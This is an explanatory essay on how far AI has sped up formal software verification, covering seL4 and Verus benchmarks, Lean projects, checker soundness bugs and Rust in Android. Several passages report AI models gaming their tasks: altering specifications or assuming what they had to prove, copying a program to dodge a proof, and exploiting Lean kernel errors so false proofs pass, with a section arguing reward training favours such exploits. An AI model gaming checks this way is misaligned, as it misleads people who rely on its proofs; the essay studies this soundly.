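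### Proving theorems that people have already stated

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, a system whose model writes a whole proof at once, without using the checker along the way. The model is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. AutoReal proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 51.67%. The best earlier result, from a system that used GPT-4, was 27.06%, but it was measured on 340 theorems chosen differently, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the choice of theorems.

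AutoReal had up to 256 attempts at each theorem:

| Attempts allowed | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37.12% |
| 64 | 46.36% |
| 128 | 50.00% |
| 256 | 51.67% |

The share of theorems proved rose slowly with more attempts, which means the model could prove some theorems easily and others hardly ever. If all of them had been equally hard, a model that proved 37% within five attempts would have proved nearly all of them within 256.

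Zhang and colleagues also gave AutoReal the definitions and lemmas that appeared in the human proof of each theorem. People verifying new software would not have this help. In a separate comparison on 105 theorems, the system proved 57 with it and 24 without.

The system built by He and colleagues did better, even though it had to find its own lemmas. It proved 2,167 seL4 theorems, which they report as 77.6% of the valid ones in their test. But most of these had short proofs. Of 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, it proved only about 20%. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. If human effort is proportional to lines of proof, automating that share would make a team about 1.6 times as fast (1/0.638).

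He and colleagues also simulated a partnership, in which the system received the beginning of each human proof and tried to finish it. Even when given the first 90% of each proof, the system failed to finish 14% of them. They calculated an average saving of 79.8%, equivalent to working about five times as fast, but this probably overstates the saving because the average counts a one-line proof as much as a long one. The 36.2% figure understates the system's usefulness because it leaves out partial help.

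In 96% of the failed searches whose depth the researchers recorded, the system had still built a chain of more than ten steps before it ran out of attempts. The most common error was citing a lemma that doesn't exist, which accounted for 61% of rejected steps in one group of failures.

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rate on large systems. The researchers collected 849 tasks from eight systems written in the programming language Rust, including operating systems and storage software. People had already verified these systems with Verus, a tool that proves many simple facts automatically and needs human hints for the rest. For each task, the researchers removed the hints from one function and asked a model to supply new ones. Tasks averaged 947 lines, about half of them specification.

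Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 81% of the tasks, at an average of 7.2 minutes and $5.61 per task. The 849 attempts cost about $4,800 in total. Sonnet 4, released four months earlier, completed 64%. Sonnet 4.5 did best with an ordinary coding agent, a short prompt and access to Verus. Its success rate fell to 67% when it was guided by a specialised system of about 15,600 additional lines of code, partly because the system forced it to work in small steps.

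Sonnet 4.5 completed every task from three of the projects but only 37% of those from the hardest, which concerned software that manages groups of servers. In that project, the human proofs it failed to replace often depended on finding a stronger invariant than the one in the theorem. Invariants also took most of the effort in one of the main seL4 proofs, so an AI with a high overall success rate may still leave much of the laborious work undone.

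### Old proofs, new proofs and leaked answers

The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, about 94% of the successful proofs differed from the human ones, and longer proofs resembled the human versions less than short ones did. This rules out simple copying, but a model could still benefit from remembering which lemmas the human proof used.

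Training on nearby proofs also helps. A system built by He and colleagues proved about 70% of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were left out of its training. On a random sample of theorems from the other parts, it proved 80% or 89%, depending on whether one uses the paper's counts or its percentages. Sledgehammer did about equally well on both groups, so the unfamiliar parts weren't harder for every tool. A team starting a new verified system wouldn't have the nearby proofs that a team extending its own could train on.

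Yang and colleagues have the best evidence that models don't depend on answers leaked into their training data. One of the eight systems they used, an operating system called Atmosphere, was not public until November 2025, after the release of every model they tested. Sonnet 4.5 completed 83% of the 157 Atmosphere tasks, slightly more than its rate across all eight systems.

Finding a new proof in a finished project is still much easier than verifying new software. Somebody has already shown that the theorem is true, arranged the code so that a proof is possible and divided the argument into manageable lemmas. In a new project, the code may be wrong, or a lemma may be false or too weak to support the next proof. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at dividing a whole project's goal into suitable specifications and lemmas.

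Atmosphere's unfinished parts offer a small test of how well AI can do verification work. One file had ten unproved lemmas. Sonnet 4.5 completed the file in 12 minutes for $11, and pointed out that the statements of five of its lemmas needed correcting. According to one of these, removing the first item of a list always leaves a list that doesn't contain that item's value. This is false for [1, 1], so Sonnet 4.5 added the condition that the list has no duplicates. Human experts agreed with all five corrections.

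The researchers also found 25 unfinished functions elsewhere in Atmosphere, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of them at an average cost of $8.45. For 17 of the 25, people had already written much of the proof. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of those when it could see the human work but only six without it. The human work evidently contained ideas that the model often couldn't come up with on its own.

Finding the relevant code is another difficulty. In most of the tests, the researchers put everything a task needed in one file. When Sonnet 4.5 worked in the full Atmosphere project instead, it completed one of two tasks. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost more than $40 before it hit a usage limit, although the model had proved the same function when given a single file.

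### Writing the program as well as the proof

A benchmark of more than 12,000 problems tests whether AI can write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. When the benchmark came out, models solved only 27% of the problems in Lean, a language in which people can write both programs and proofs. For a master's thesis at MIT, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, selected 423 of the better Lean problems and tested newer models on them. GPT-5.4's results depended greatly on how it worked:

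| How GPT-5.4 worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Five attempts, with no reasoning beforehand | 24.6% |
| Ten calls to the model, with reasoning, a record of earlier attempts and a search tool for lemmas | 60.3% |
| The same kind of set-up with 50 calls | 95.0% |

Under nearly the same conditions as in the first row, the older GPT-5 solved 22.5% of these problems. So using the newer model made little difference until it could reason, search and learn from its errors. A low score in an older test may therefore reflect the set-up more than the model. With ten calls, the whole test cost $65 at list prices, or about 15 cents per problem.

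These programs are small, for example routines for arithmetic on very large numbers, and success on them may not carry over to large systems. AutoVerus, an earlier AI system, verified 90% of 150 small Rust programs but completed only 20% of the tasks that Yang and colleagues took from real systems.

Spiwack (2026), who has a doctorate in the field, describes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* how he built a small SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. He wrote the specifications, and an AI agent wrote all the proofs and almost all the code. This was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing the program by hand without a proof.

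Writing the specification took Spiwack a good part of the time. The main invariant alone was about 50 lines, and he forgot parts of it. The agent would then spend a long time trying to prove something unprovable before he found the mistake. The agent was good, though, at producing counterexamples that explained what was wrong. Spiwack also had to read the code carefully, because the specification didn't cover the program's speed and the agent often wrote slow code.

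The file containing the proofs is more than 7,000 lines long. Spiwack estimates that writing the proofs used about 100 times as many tokens as writing the program itself. He often used up a week's allowance in less than two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results. This was one small project by one person, but it was done in 2026 with recent models and is a more realistic test than recovering the missing proofs of a finished system.

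### Who writes the specification

AI can draft specifications too. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to check 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments about VEIL. VEIL is a method for proving that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. Claude translated the definitions and theorems into Lean and then proved the theorems, mostly on its own.

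The proofs needed little human attention, because Lean rejects incorrect ones. The people spent most of their time on the definitions and theorem statements, which took dozens of rounds of revision. Claude often put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order, which is like confusing "every lock has a key that opens it" with "one key opens every lock". It also described attackers who knew less than a real attacker would, which makes a security theorem easier to prove but less useful.

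Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and use AI only for the proofs. The exercise was still worthwhile for Succinct because it showed that one of the protocols had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than the paper claimed, although the error made no difference in practice. It verified the paper's mathematics but did not check whether the company's software follows the paper.

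Lean Squad, a workflow from GitHub's research group, automates much more of the work. According to *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), its AI agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in the software that flies a drone.

The bugs Lean Squad found are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems it proved. An AI that chooses its own theorems can prove many easy ones, such as that sorting a list doesn't change its length. Agents also tend to specify what the code already does, including its mistakes. Lean Squad's results show that AI can look for properties worth checking with little effort, but somebody who knows the software still has to judge whether the proved theorems include the ones that matter for security.

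People also have to make sure that AI doesn't change a specification to make its task easier. Although Yang and colleagues told the models they tested not to do this, Sonnet 4 cheated in 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 in 7% and GPT-5 in 2%. Some models assumed what they had to prove, and others altered the conditions that a function had to meet. When the researchers gave them a program that detects such changes, the rate fell below 1.5% for all models. Spiwack's agent once copied his whole program to avoid having to prove a revised version correct, but Dalal never caught Claude taking a shortcut.

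Automatic detection works well when a person has settled the specification beforehand, because the tool only has to compare two texts. It doesn't help if the AI wrote the original specification and got it wrong.

### Compression, cryptography and Signal

The best-known program that AI has both written and verified is lean-zip. A presentation by the developers of Lean describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, the compression library, from C to Lean without human help, passed the library's tests and proved the result correct. In simplified notation, the main theorem is

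decompress(compress(*data*, *level*), *max*) = *data*, if *data* has at most *max* bytes.

The theorem means that anyone who compresses a file at any level and then decompresses it gets the same file back, provided that it fits within the size limit. But the theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't prove that files get smaller or that other programs can read the compressed files. The tests check those points on some examples. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while an attacker would send a malformed file made with something else.

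The presentation gives better figures for another project, in which Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply new strategies, so an expert was still guiding the AI, as Kleppmann had described in December 2025.

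Several organisations now want to verify much larger and more widely used software. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust, and uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the code into Lean for verification. Programmers don't have to write the code in a special style for Microsoft's engineers to verify it.

Signal Shot aims to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal and the Rust code that implements it. *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026), by Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, described the project in early May as recently launched. Signal is working with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit that develops Lean. They plan to use Aeneas and AI, among other tools, but the project does not yet show how much verification work AI can do.

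Its partners also face slow proof tools, which better AI alone wouldn't fix. Before anyone can prove a program correct, a tool has to turn the code into logical statements. In Lean's standard framework, the time this takes grows faster than the program's length. Lean's developers built a new framework, SymM, and in their test the time grew only in proportion to length, up to the largest size they tried. They say that verifying something as large as Signal would otherwise be too slow. Checking is also slow in seL4, where He and colleagues found that a single proof step in one part of the project took more than a minute. With delays like that, even a very good AI prover would spend much of its time waiting for the tools to finish.

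### Keeping proofs up to date

Proofs also need repair when programmers change the code. The seL4 team spent about a person-year repairing proofs for one new feature. A small change to one data structure can break proofs in many places, and fixing each one by hand is slow and tedious.

Spiwack considers maintaining proofs one of the things AI does well. When he changed his program, the agent updated the proofs to match. It could also identify that a proof needed a new lemma in another file and add it there, whereas older automatic tools only report the error. He cites a larger case in which Nik Swamy used AI to move an entire verified garbage collector (a program that frees unused memory) from one version of the language F* to another. This still took a lot of labour, but much less than doing it by hand.

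SymCrypt's engineers have similar hopes. They regularly rewrite parts of the library to run faster on particular processors, and Lean's developers say the proofs adapt to these changes. Son Ho, who works on the project at Microsoft, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." He gives no figures. Cryptographic code also has unusually clear specifications, so other software may be harder to keep verified.

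Automatic repair makes it harder to notice when a theorem has changed, because the edit can be among thousands of lines of revised proof. A change to the program may require a change to the theorem, but the agent may also weaken the theorem without a good reason. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements separate, with almost no proof around them, so that any change stands out.

He also lost track of how his proofs worked. When one took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was stuck or the proof was badly organised, so he couldn't help. People who write proofs by hand notice poor organisation because it makes the work unpleasant, and they usually fix it. An agent keeps working on the badly organised proof, which uses more tokens and so costs its owner more.

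### How much faster verification has become

Nobody has yet given matched teams the same large verification project with and without AI. The available estimates compare real or simulated work with somebody's judgement of how long it would otherwise take:

| Work | Speed-up | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 theorems (He and colleagues) | 1.6 to 5 times | Share of existing human proofs that AI could replace |
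| Move borrow checker | 4 to 5 times | An estimate of five to six months without AI |
| VEIL (Dalal) | 5 to 10 times | A rule of thumb that a formal proof takes ten times as long as a written one |
| lf-lean (Theorem Labs) | 350 times | The company's figure for its own project |

The Move figure assumes about 21 working days in a month. For VEIL, people spent one to two times as long on the formal version as on the paper. Apart from the company's claim, the estimates fall in or just below the 3-to-10-times range that A Strange Attractor considered most plausible. These estimates may already be too low, because the seL4 tests used small models and the other two projects used versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced.

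A speed-up of 4 to 10 times would be enough to verify Linux within 7,500 person-years only if Linux divided into about 4,000 independent modules. The measured speed-ups matter much more for software the size of seL4. The seL4 team estimates that another such kernel would take eight person-years, which a fivefold speed-up would reduce to 1.6.

Faster proofs can reduce the work of verification only so far, because the specifications also take effort. seL4's specifications and two main correctness proofs took 11.5 person-years, of which the specifications took 0.5. If AI had produced the proofs without any human effort, only that 0.5 would have remained, a speed-up of 23 times. Any further gain would have to come from help with the specifications.

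But specification may be feasible even for very large programs. If the work grew in proportion to the code, specifying Linux would take about 2,000 person-years, well below the 7,500. People could then write all the specifications themselves, provided that AI could find the invariants and do the rest. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody designed Linux to be verified and much of what it should do is only unwritten convention among its developers.

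## What a proof leaves unprotected

However cheap AI makes proofs, each one covers only the code, the properties and the machine that its authors described. Someone could prove that the copying function from the FreeBSD example never overruns its buffer, and an attacker might still succeed through one of these gaps:

| Gap | How it could affect the copying function |
|---|---|
| Code outside the proof | Another function writes past the end of the same buffer |
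| Wrong or missing specification | Nothing forbids reading past the end of the source, so the function copies out a neighbouring password |
| Faulty translation | The proof treats *n* as a number of any size, but on the machine *n* returns to 0 after its maximum |
| Error in the checker | The checker accepts a "proof" that 400 ≤ 96 |
| Hardware or timing | A memory fault changes *n* after the check, or the time a copy takes reveals a secret length |

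### Code around the proof and underneath it

In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip, the compression library that AI had written and verified, by having a Claude agent attack it over a weekend. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that he first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect memory errors as a program runs, and wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two flaws outside it.

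One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. Each archive records how much data it contains, and lean-zip didn't compare this number with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive could list its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An attacker could use this to stop the program from working for its users (denial of service).

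The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*, because each array has a 24-byte header. A 64-bit machine counts up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again at 0, so if *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads a file of practically unlimited length into them, which is the same type of error as FreeBSD's. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have helped, because all of them assume that the runtime works.

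The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it may not be due mainly to the theorems. Lean already stops ordinary code from writing outside an array, and lean-zip's main theorem is about getting the original data back, not about memory. The test can't show how much of the result came from the language and how much from the theorems.

Verified systems had similar problems long before AI wrote any of them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a 2017 paper by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reported 16 bugs in three verified programs that each run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Most arose because verified code relied on false assumptions about the unverified code it interacted with. The team built a testing tool that could find 13 of the 16 automatically. Verified systems therefore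 still need testing, but testers can concentrate on a small part of them.

### The dispute over libcrux

Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, accuses the company Cryspen of overstating what its proofs cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two Cryspen cryptographic libraries that the messaging app Signal uses. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, including one that made Signal fail to decrypt some real messages. Another of the nine was in a 32-bit counter that gives each encrypted message a different number. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returns to 0 and repeats numbers, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

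The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains three of them. The simplest concerns ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by squeezing numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits. To recover a number from its compressed form *x*, a program calculates 3,329 × *x* / 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder, which gives

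(3,329 × *x* + 2^(*d* − 1)) / 2^*d*.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(*d* − 1) in the decompression step. Its author had apparently reused the number from the compression step, where 1,664 is correct because that step divides by 3,329. With *d* = 4 and *x* = 1, the specification gave 312 instead of 208.

Cryspen's program used the right formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. Nobody noticed because the build system accepted the relevant module's proofs without checking them. The same practice hid a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers are always 0 or 1, when they can be as large as 4,095. By default, the build system skipped modules that were slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ever checked them. Cryspen's status table still listed that module as verified for correctness, while a comment in its file gave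 it a weaker status.

Kobeissi counts all four of these errors as vulnerabilities, but by his firm's own account the running code was correct in at least two of them, so an attacker could not have exploited those two. They still matter because a future mistake in the program could have gone unnoticed, or somebody could have "corrected" the program to match a wrong specification.

Bhargavan, of Cryspen, replied on 12 February 2026, before Kobeissi's firm published these errors. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code and one of them his own, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He called libcrux a young, pre-release library that is only partly verified, and said Cryspen carefully documents which parts have proofs. Symbolic Software objects that he left out four of the six vulnerabilities known by then, including the repeating counter.

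The two sides still disagree about what counts as verified code. If a module is verified only once a checker has accepted its proofs, these modules were not verified, and Bhargavan's statement may be literally true. But users relied on a status table that called at least one of them verified. Bhargavan doesn't claim that specifications are always right, and mentions that the developers of HACL*, the older library he worked on, corrected theirs twice. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He says the two projects differ greatly in how clearly they document what is proved and in whether they rerun the proofs automatically, and that both practices are much easier to fix than the mathematics.

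No automatic process can detect a requirement that nobody thought of, though one can detect an unchecked proof. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* (New York Times, November 2026) that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

### When the proof describes a different program

Verification tools often translate a program into another language before anyone proves anything about it. If the translation changes the program's meaning, a valid proof may not apply to the program people run.

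Cryspen uses a tool called hax, which translates part of the Rust language into F*, a language designed for proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examined hax's 35 translation steps and found three ways a proof can cover less than it seems to. Some steps distort details of the program that matter for security. For some operations, hax assumes they work but doesn't state what they guarantee. It also lets programmers add unproved facts to a proof.

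Kobeissi demonstrated these problems with five programs based on standard cryptographic methods. Each contained a deliberate security gap, but compiled, passed its tests and went through hax without a warning. In one, the gap depends on how the programmer compiles the code, because Rust programs can behave differently in test and release versions. For example, the counter in hpke-rs silently returned to 0 only in release versions.

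Kobeissi wrote the five programs to exploit hax, so they don't show that libcrux contains the same gaps. They matter more to anyone who accepts verified code from a supplier they don't trust, or from an AI that may take shortcuts. Bhargavan's reply came two months earlier, so it doesn't address the programs. He did say that users have to trust hax, along with F* and the Rust compiler, so the two mainly disagree about how much to trust hax.

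Lean also had a translation error. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the result was empty and the compiled version to prove that it wasn't, then used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

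A single contradiction lets someone prove anything. Suppose a proof checker accepts 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 304 gives 0 = 304, and adding 96 gives 96 = 400. Someone could then prove that the original FreeBSD code is safe, because they could prove that a 400-byte request fits in a 96-byte buffer.

This trick worked only if the proof used an option that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its checker. Lean lists that option among the proof's assumptions when a user asks for them, so a careful reader could have noticed it. Trail of Bits found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and made the two versions of the function agree within five days.

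### False proofs that the checker accepted

Errors in the checker are harder to spot, because a false proof then looks the same as a valid one. Lean's checker is a small program called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof without listing any unusual assumptions.

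Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check part of certain data type definitions. Lean's ordinary interface does check that part, so Kumar's file contained a program that bypassed the interface and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

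The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. It checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but had an unrelated error, which its developer had corrected a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file exploited both this error and the kernel's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

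According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the fix came out on 28 July, and the flaw could get past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, extracts the finished proof as plain data and confirms that it proves the intended statement. The next major release, on 10 August, fixed at least three more errors that could have let the kernel accept false proofs. Only one of those three could get past comparator on its own, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026).

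In September, Lean's developers published three more ways to prove a contradiction in Lean. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, having used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains each one.

One exploited the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. If the kernel had found that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, it recorded that *A* equals *C*. But when it compared *A* and *C* directly, it sometimes couldn't confirm that they were equal, so its answer depended on which comparisons it had already made. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two false proofs. The kernel now records each comparison separately.

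Another flaw involved Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. Because of this rule, Lean must prevent anyone from hiding different data in two such proofs and then extracting it. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a statement, it skipped this safeguard instead of rejecting the input. The kernel now rejects such input.

The last one overflowed a counter. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory so that it can free the object once none of them need it. An attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could push a 32-bit counter past its maximum, make Lean free an object still in use, and use that error to build a false proof. The counter now stops at its maximum.

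| False proof | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof" | Old version accepted it, current version rejects it | Had the same error |
| Remembered comparisons | Rejected it | Not reported |
| Data hidden in a proof | Accepted it | Believed not to have the error |
| Overflowing counter | Not affected | Not reported |

A second checker therefore helped in most cases, but only if the user kept it up to date. More checkers are now available. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* gives the results of testing 18 programs on a false proof based on hidden data. Fifteen rejected it and one crashed. The two that accepted it were an old version of the official kernel and a program that apparently only reads the file. Several of the 15 have names that suggest they are variants of nanoda, so they may share some of its errors.

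None of these reports identifies a real verified program whose proof depended on one of the flaws. All three September flaws required deliberately crafted input, so they posed little risk to a team checking its own honest work.

### When AI optimises for acceptance

A team that lets AI write its proofs can't assume that the proofs are genuine. Developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts a proof. Suppose that for a hard theorem, one attempt in 10,000 is a genuine proof and one in 1,000 exploits an error in the checker. In 10,000 attempts, the checker then accepts about 11 proofs, ten of them false. Training on those would teach the model to look for errors in the checker. A person's mistaken proof rarely passes by accident, because the mistake has to match an error in the checker. But a model that makes millions of attempts and keeps those that pass can find such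 errors without anyone intending it to.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. Proofs from a model trained in this way need the checks for malicious proofs, even if nobody meant any harm. Rute (2025) wrote on Lean's discussion forum in December that AI had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make false proofs look believable. After the Collatz case, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) quoted Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that such cases would keep happening because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

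People can't make up for checker errors by reading the proofs themselves. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with the help of Claude. His proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof after running the checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that an error in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is a good reason to use several versions, but the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof with hidden data. If an AI searches for a proof that both checkers will accept, their errors will also coincide more often than they would by chance.

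In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, agree that AI will find more errors in Lean and will cheat if it can. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose, with Max betting that this will happen. Max expects companies to train models heavily on Lean because the checker supplies a clear reward, and says it is uncertain whether OpenAI's models found their errors on request or while cheating in training.

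Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, bets against it because a false proof built to fool the kernel also has to look normal under every other kind of inspection. For example, if someone writes Kumar's malformed definition as ordinary Lean code, the interface rejects it at once. Thomas admits that he may not have thought of every way to cheat, and that he has said little about theorem statements that don't mean what they seem to. His bet also covers only proofs that experts have a reason to examine, such as a disproof of a famous conjecture. They probably wouldn't examine one lemma among the thousands behind a compression library.

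Attackers could also exploit such errors, for example by selling software with a hidden flaw and a forged proof that it is safe. But AI helps the checkers' developers find errors before attackers do, as Selsam's reports show. A proof checker is far better suited to exhaustive search than a browser because it is small and seldom needs new features. People can also verify the checker itself. lean4lean's developers are working towards this, and Kumar's company uses Candle, a checker that has already been verified.

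### Hardware and timing

Even with a perfect checker, a proof shows only that a program is correct on the machine the proof describes. The seL4 proofs, for example, assume that the hardware behaves as documented. If a fault, radiation or an attack such as Rowhammer makes it misbehave, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". The proofs also assume that the kernel's small amount of assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct.

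The proofs cover only one processor core, which matters because with two cores, one can change data while the other is using it. Suppose the first core checks that *n* is at most 96, and the second changes *n* to 400 before the copy begins. The copy then overruns the buffer even though the check was correct. Heiser's group is working on a proof for systems in which each core runs its own instance of the kernel, which avoids much of the difficulty because the instances share little.

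The proofs don't cover timing because the processor's description deliberately leaves out how long each instruction takes. Timing can reveal a secret even if a program always gives the right answer. For example, a lock might compare a four-digit PIN with the correct one and stop at the first wrong digit. An attacker who can measure the delay learns how many digits were right, and needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. A specification that covers only the lock's answers would allow this attack.

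Cryptographers try to avoid such leaks by writing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is. Bhargavan says libcrux does this, but compilers can undo it when they rearrange code to run faster. Cryspen has no proof about the compiled program's timing. Some tools can prove that low-level code avoids certain leaks of this kind, so more work could close part of this gap. Proof can't do much about a faulty memory chip unless designers can describe the fault precisely and add protection against it.

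### Attacks that need no flaw

Attackers can also get into a system that has no flaws. If somebody steals an employee's password, a verified login program will correctly let the thief in. In Verizon's 2025 annual study of data breaches, attackers first got in with stolen passwords or other credentials in 22% of cases, by exploiting a vulnerability in 20%, and by phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%. These figures exclude breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misconduct. They also predate the 2026 AI models, so vulnerabilities may now account for a larger share.

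On those figures, perfect software would have prevented at most about a fifth of the breaches, and fewer if some attackers had turned to passwords instead. Verified systems can still limit the damage. On seL4, for example, an attacker with the password to a payroll program can be kept from reaching the company's other files. But a payroll clerk has to be able to pay people, so anyone who has the clerk's password or can deceive the clerk can get payments sent too. When criminals used a fake video call to steal $25 million in Hong Kong, the bank's software could have met its specification and still sent the money.

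## Memory-safe languages, isolation and automatic rewriting

Defenders do not need to prove a whole program correct to remove many of the flaws that attackers use. Most serious vulnerabilities are errors in handling memory. A memory-safe language prevents most of them, and isolation can limit the damage from the rest.

### What the Rust compiler checks

The C language lets a program read or write any address it can calculate. Rust, a newer language for the same kinds of software, gives each piece of data one owner and frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow a reference to the data, but only if the compiler can confirm that the reference won't outlast it. In this simplified example, it can't:

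```
let r;
{
    let buf = [0; 96];
    r = &buf;        // r refers to buf
}                    // buf's memory is free for other uses
print(r);            // the compiler rejects this line
```

The Rust compiler rejects the program, so the error never reaches a user. A C compiler would accept the equivalent program, which might then read another user's data from the same memory.

The compiler can't know in advance how long a network request will be, so Rust also checks lengths while the program runs. If FreeBSD's file server had been written in Rust, a 97-byte credential would have stopped the program instead of overrunning the 96 bytes available. An attacker could still have crashed the server, but couldn't have taken control of it this way.

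These checks amount to an automatic proof of a very short specification. They take little computation even in large programs because each function's first line contains all the information the compiler needs about the references the function takes and returns. The compiler can check functions one at a time, so the work doesn't grow with the square of the program's length. However, the compiler rejects some safe programs, so programmers have to write code that it can check.

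Some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Code around such a block should be sound, meaning that no safe code calling it can cause a memory error. The Rust Project's Miri tool runs a program and checks for forbidden operations, but the project warns that Miri cannot ensure soundness. Like a fuzzer, it checks only the runs that somebody tries. A proof could cover every possible caller, and unsafe blocks are usually short. The compiler can also be wrong, and *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) studies errors in the part that is supposed to reject unsafe programs.

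### What happened in Android

Google has moved much of the new code in Android, its phone operating system, to Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over about the same period. The share fell below 20% in 2025. A fall in the number is better evidence than a fall in the share, as with Mosk's zero-days.

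Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release.

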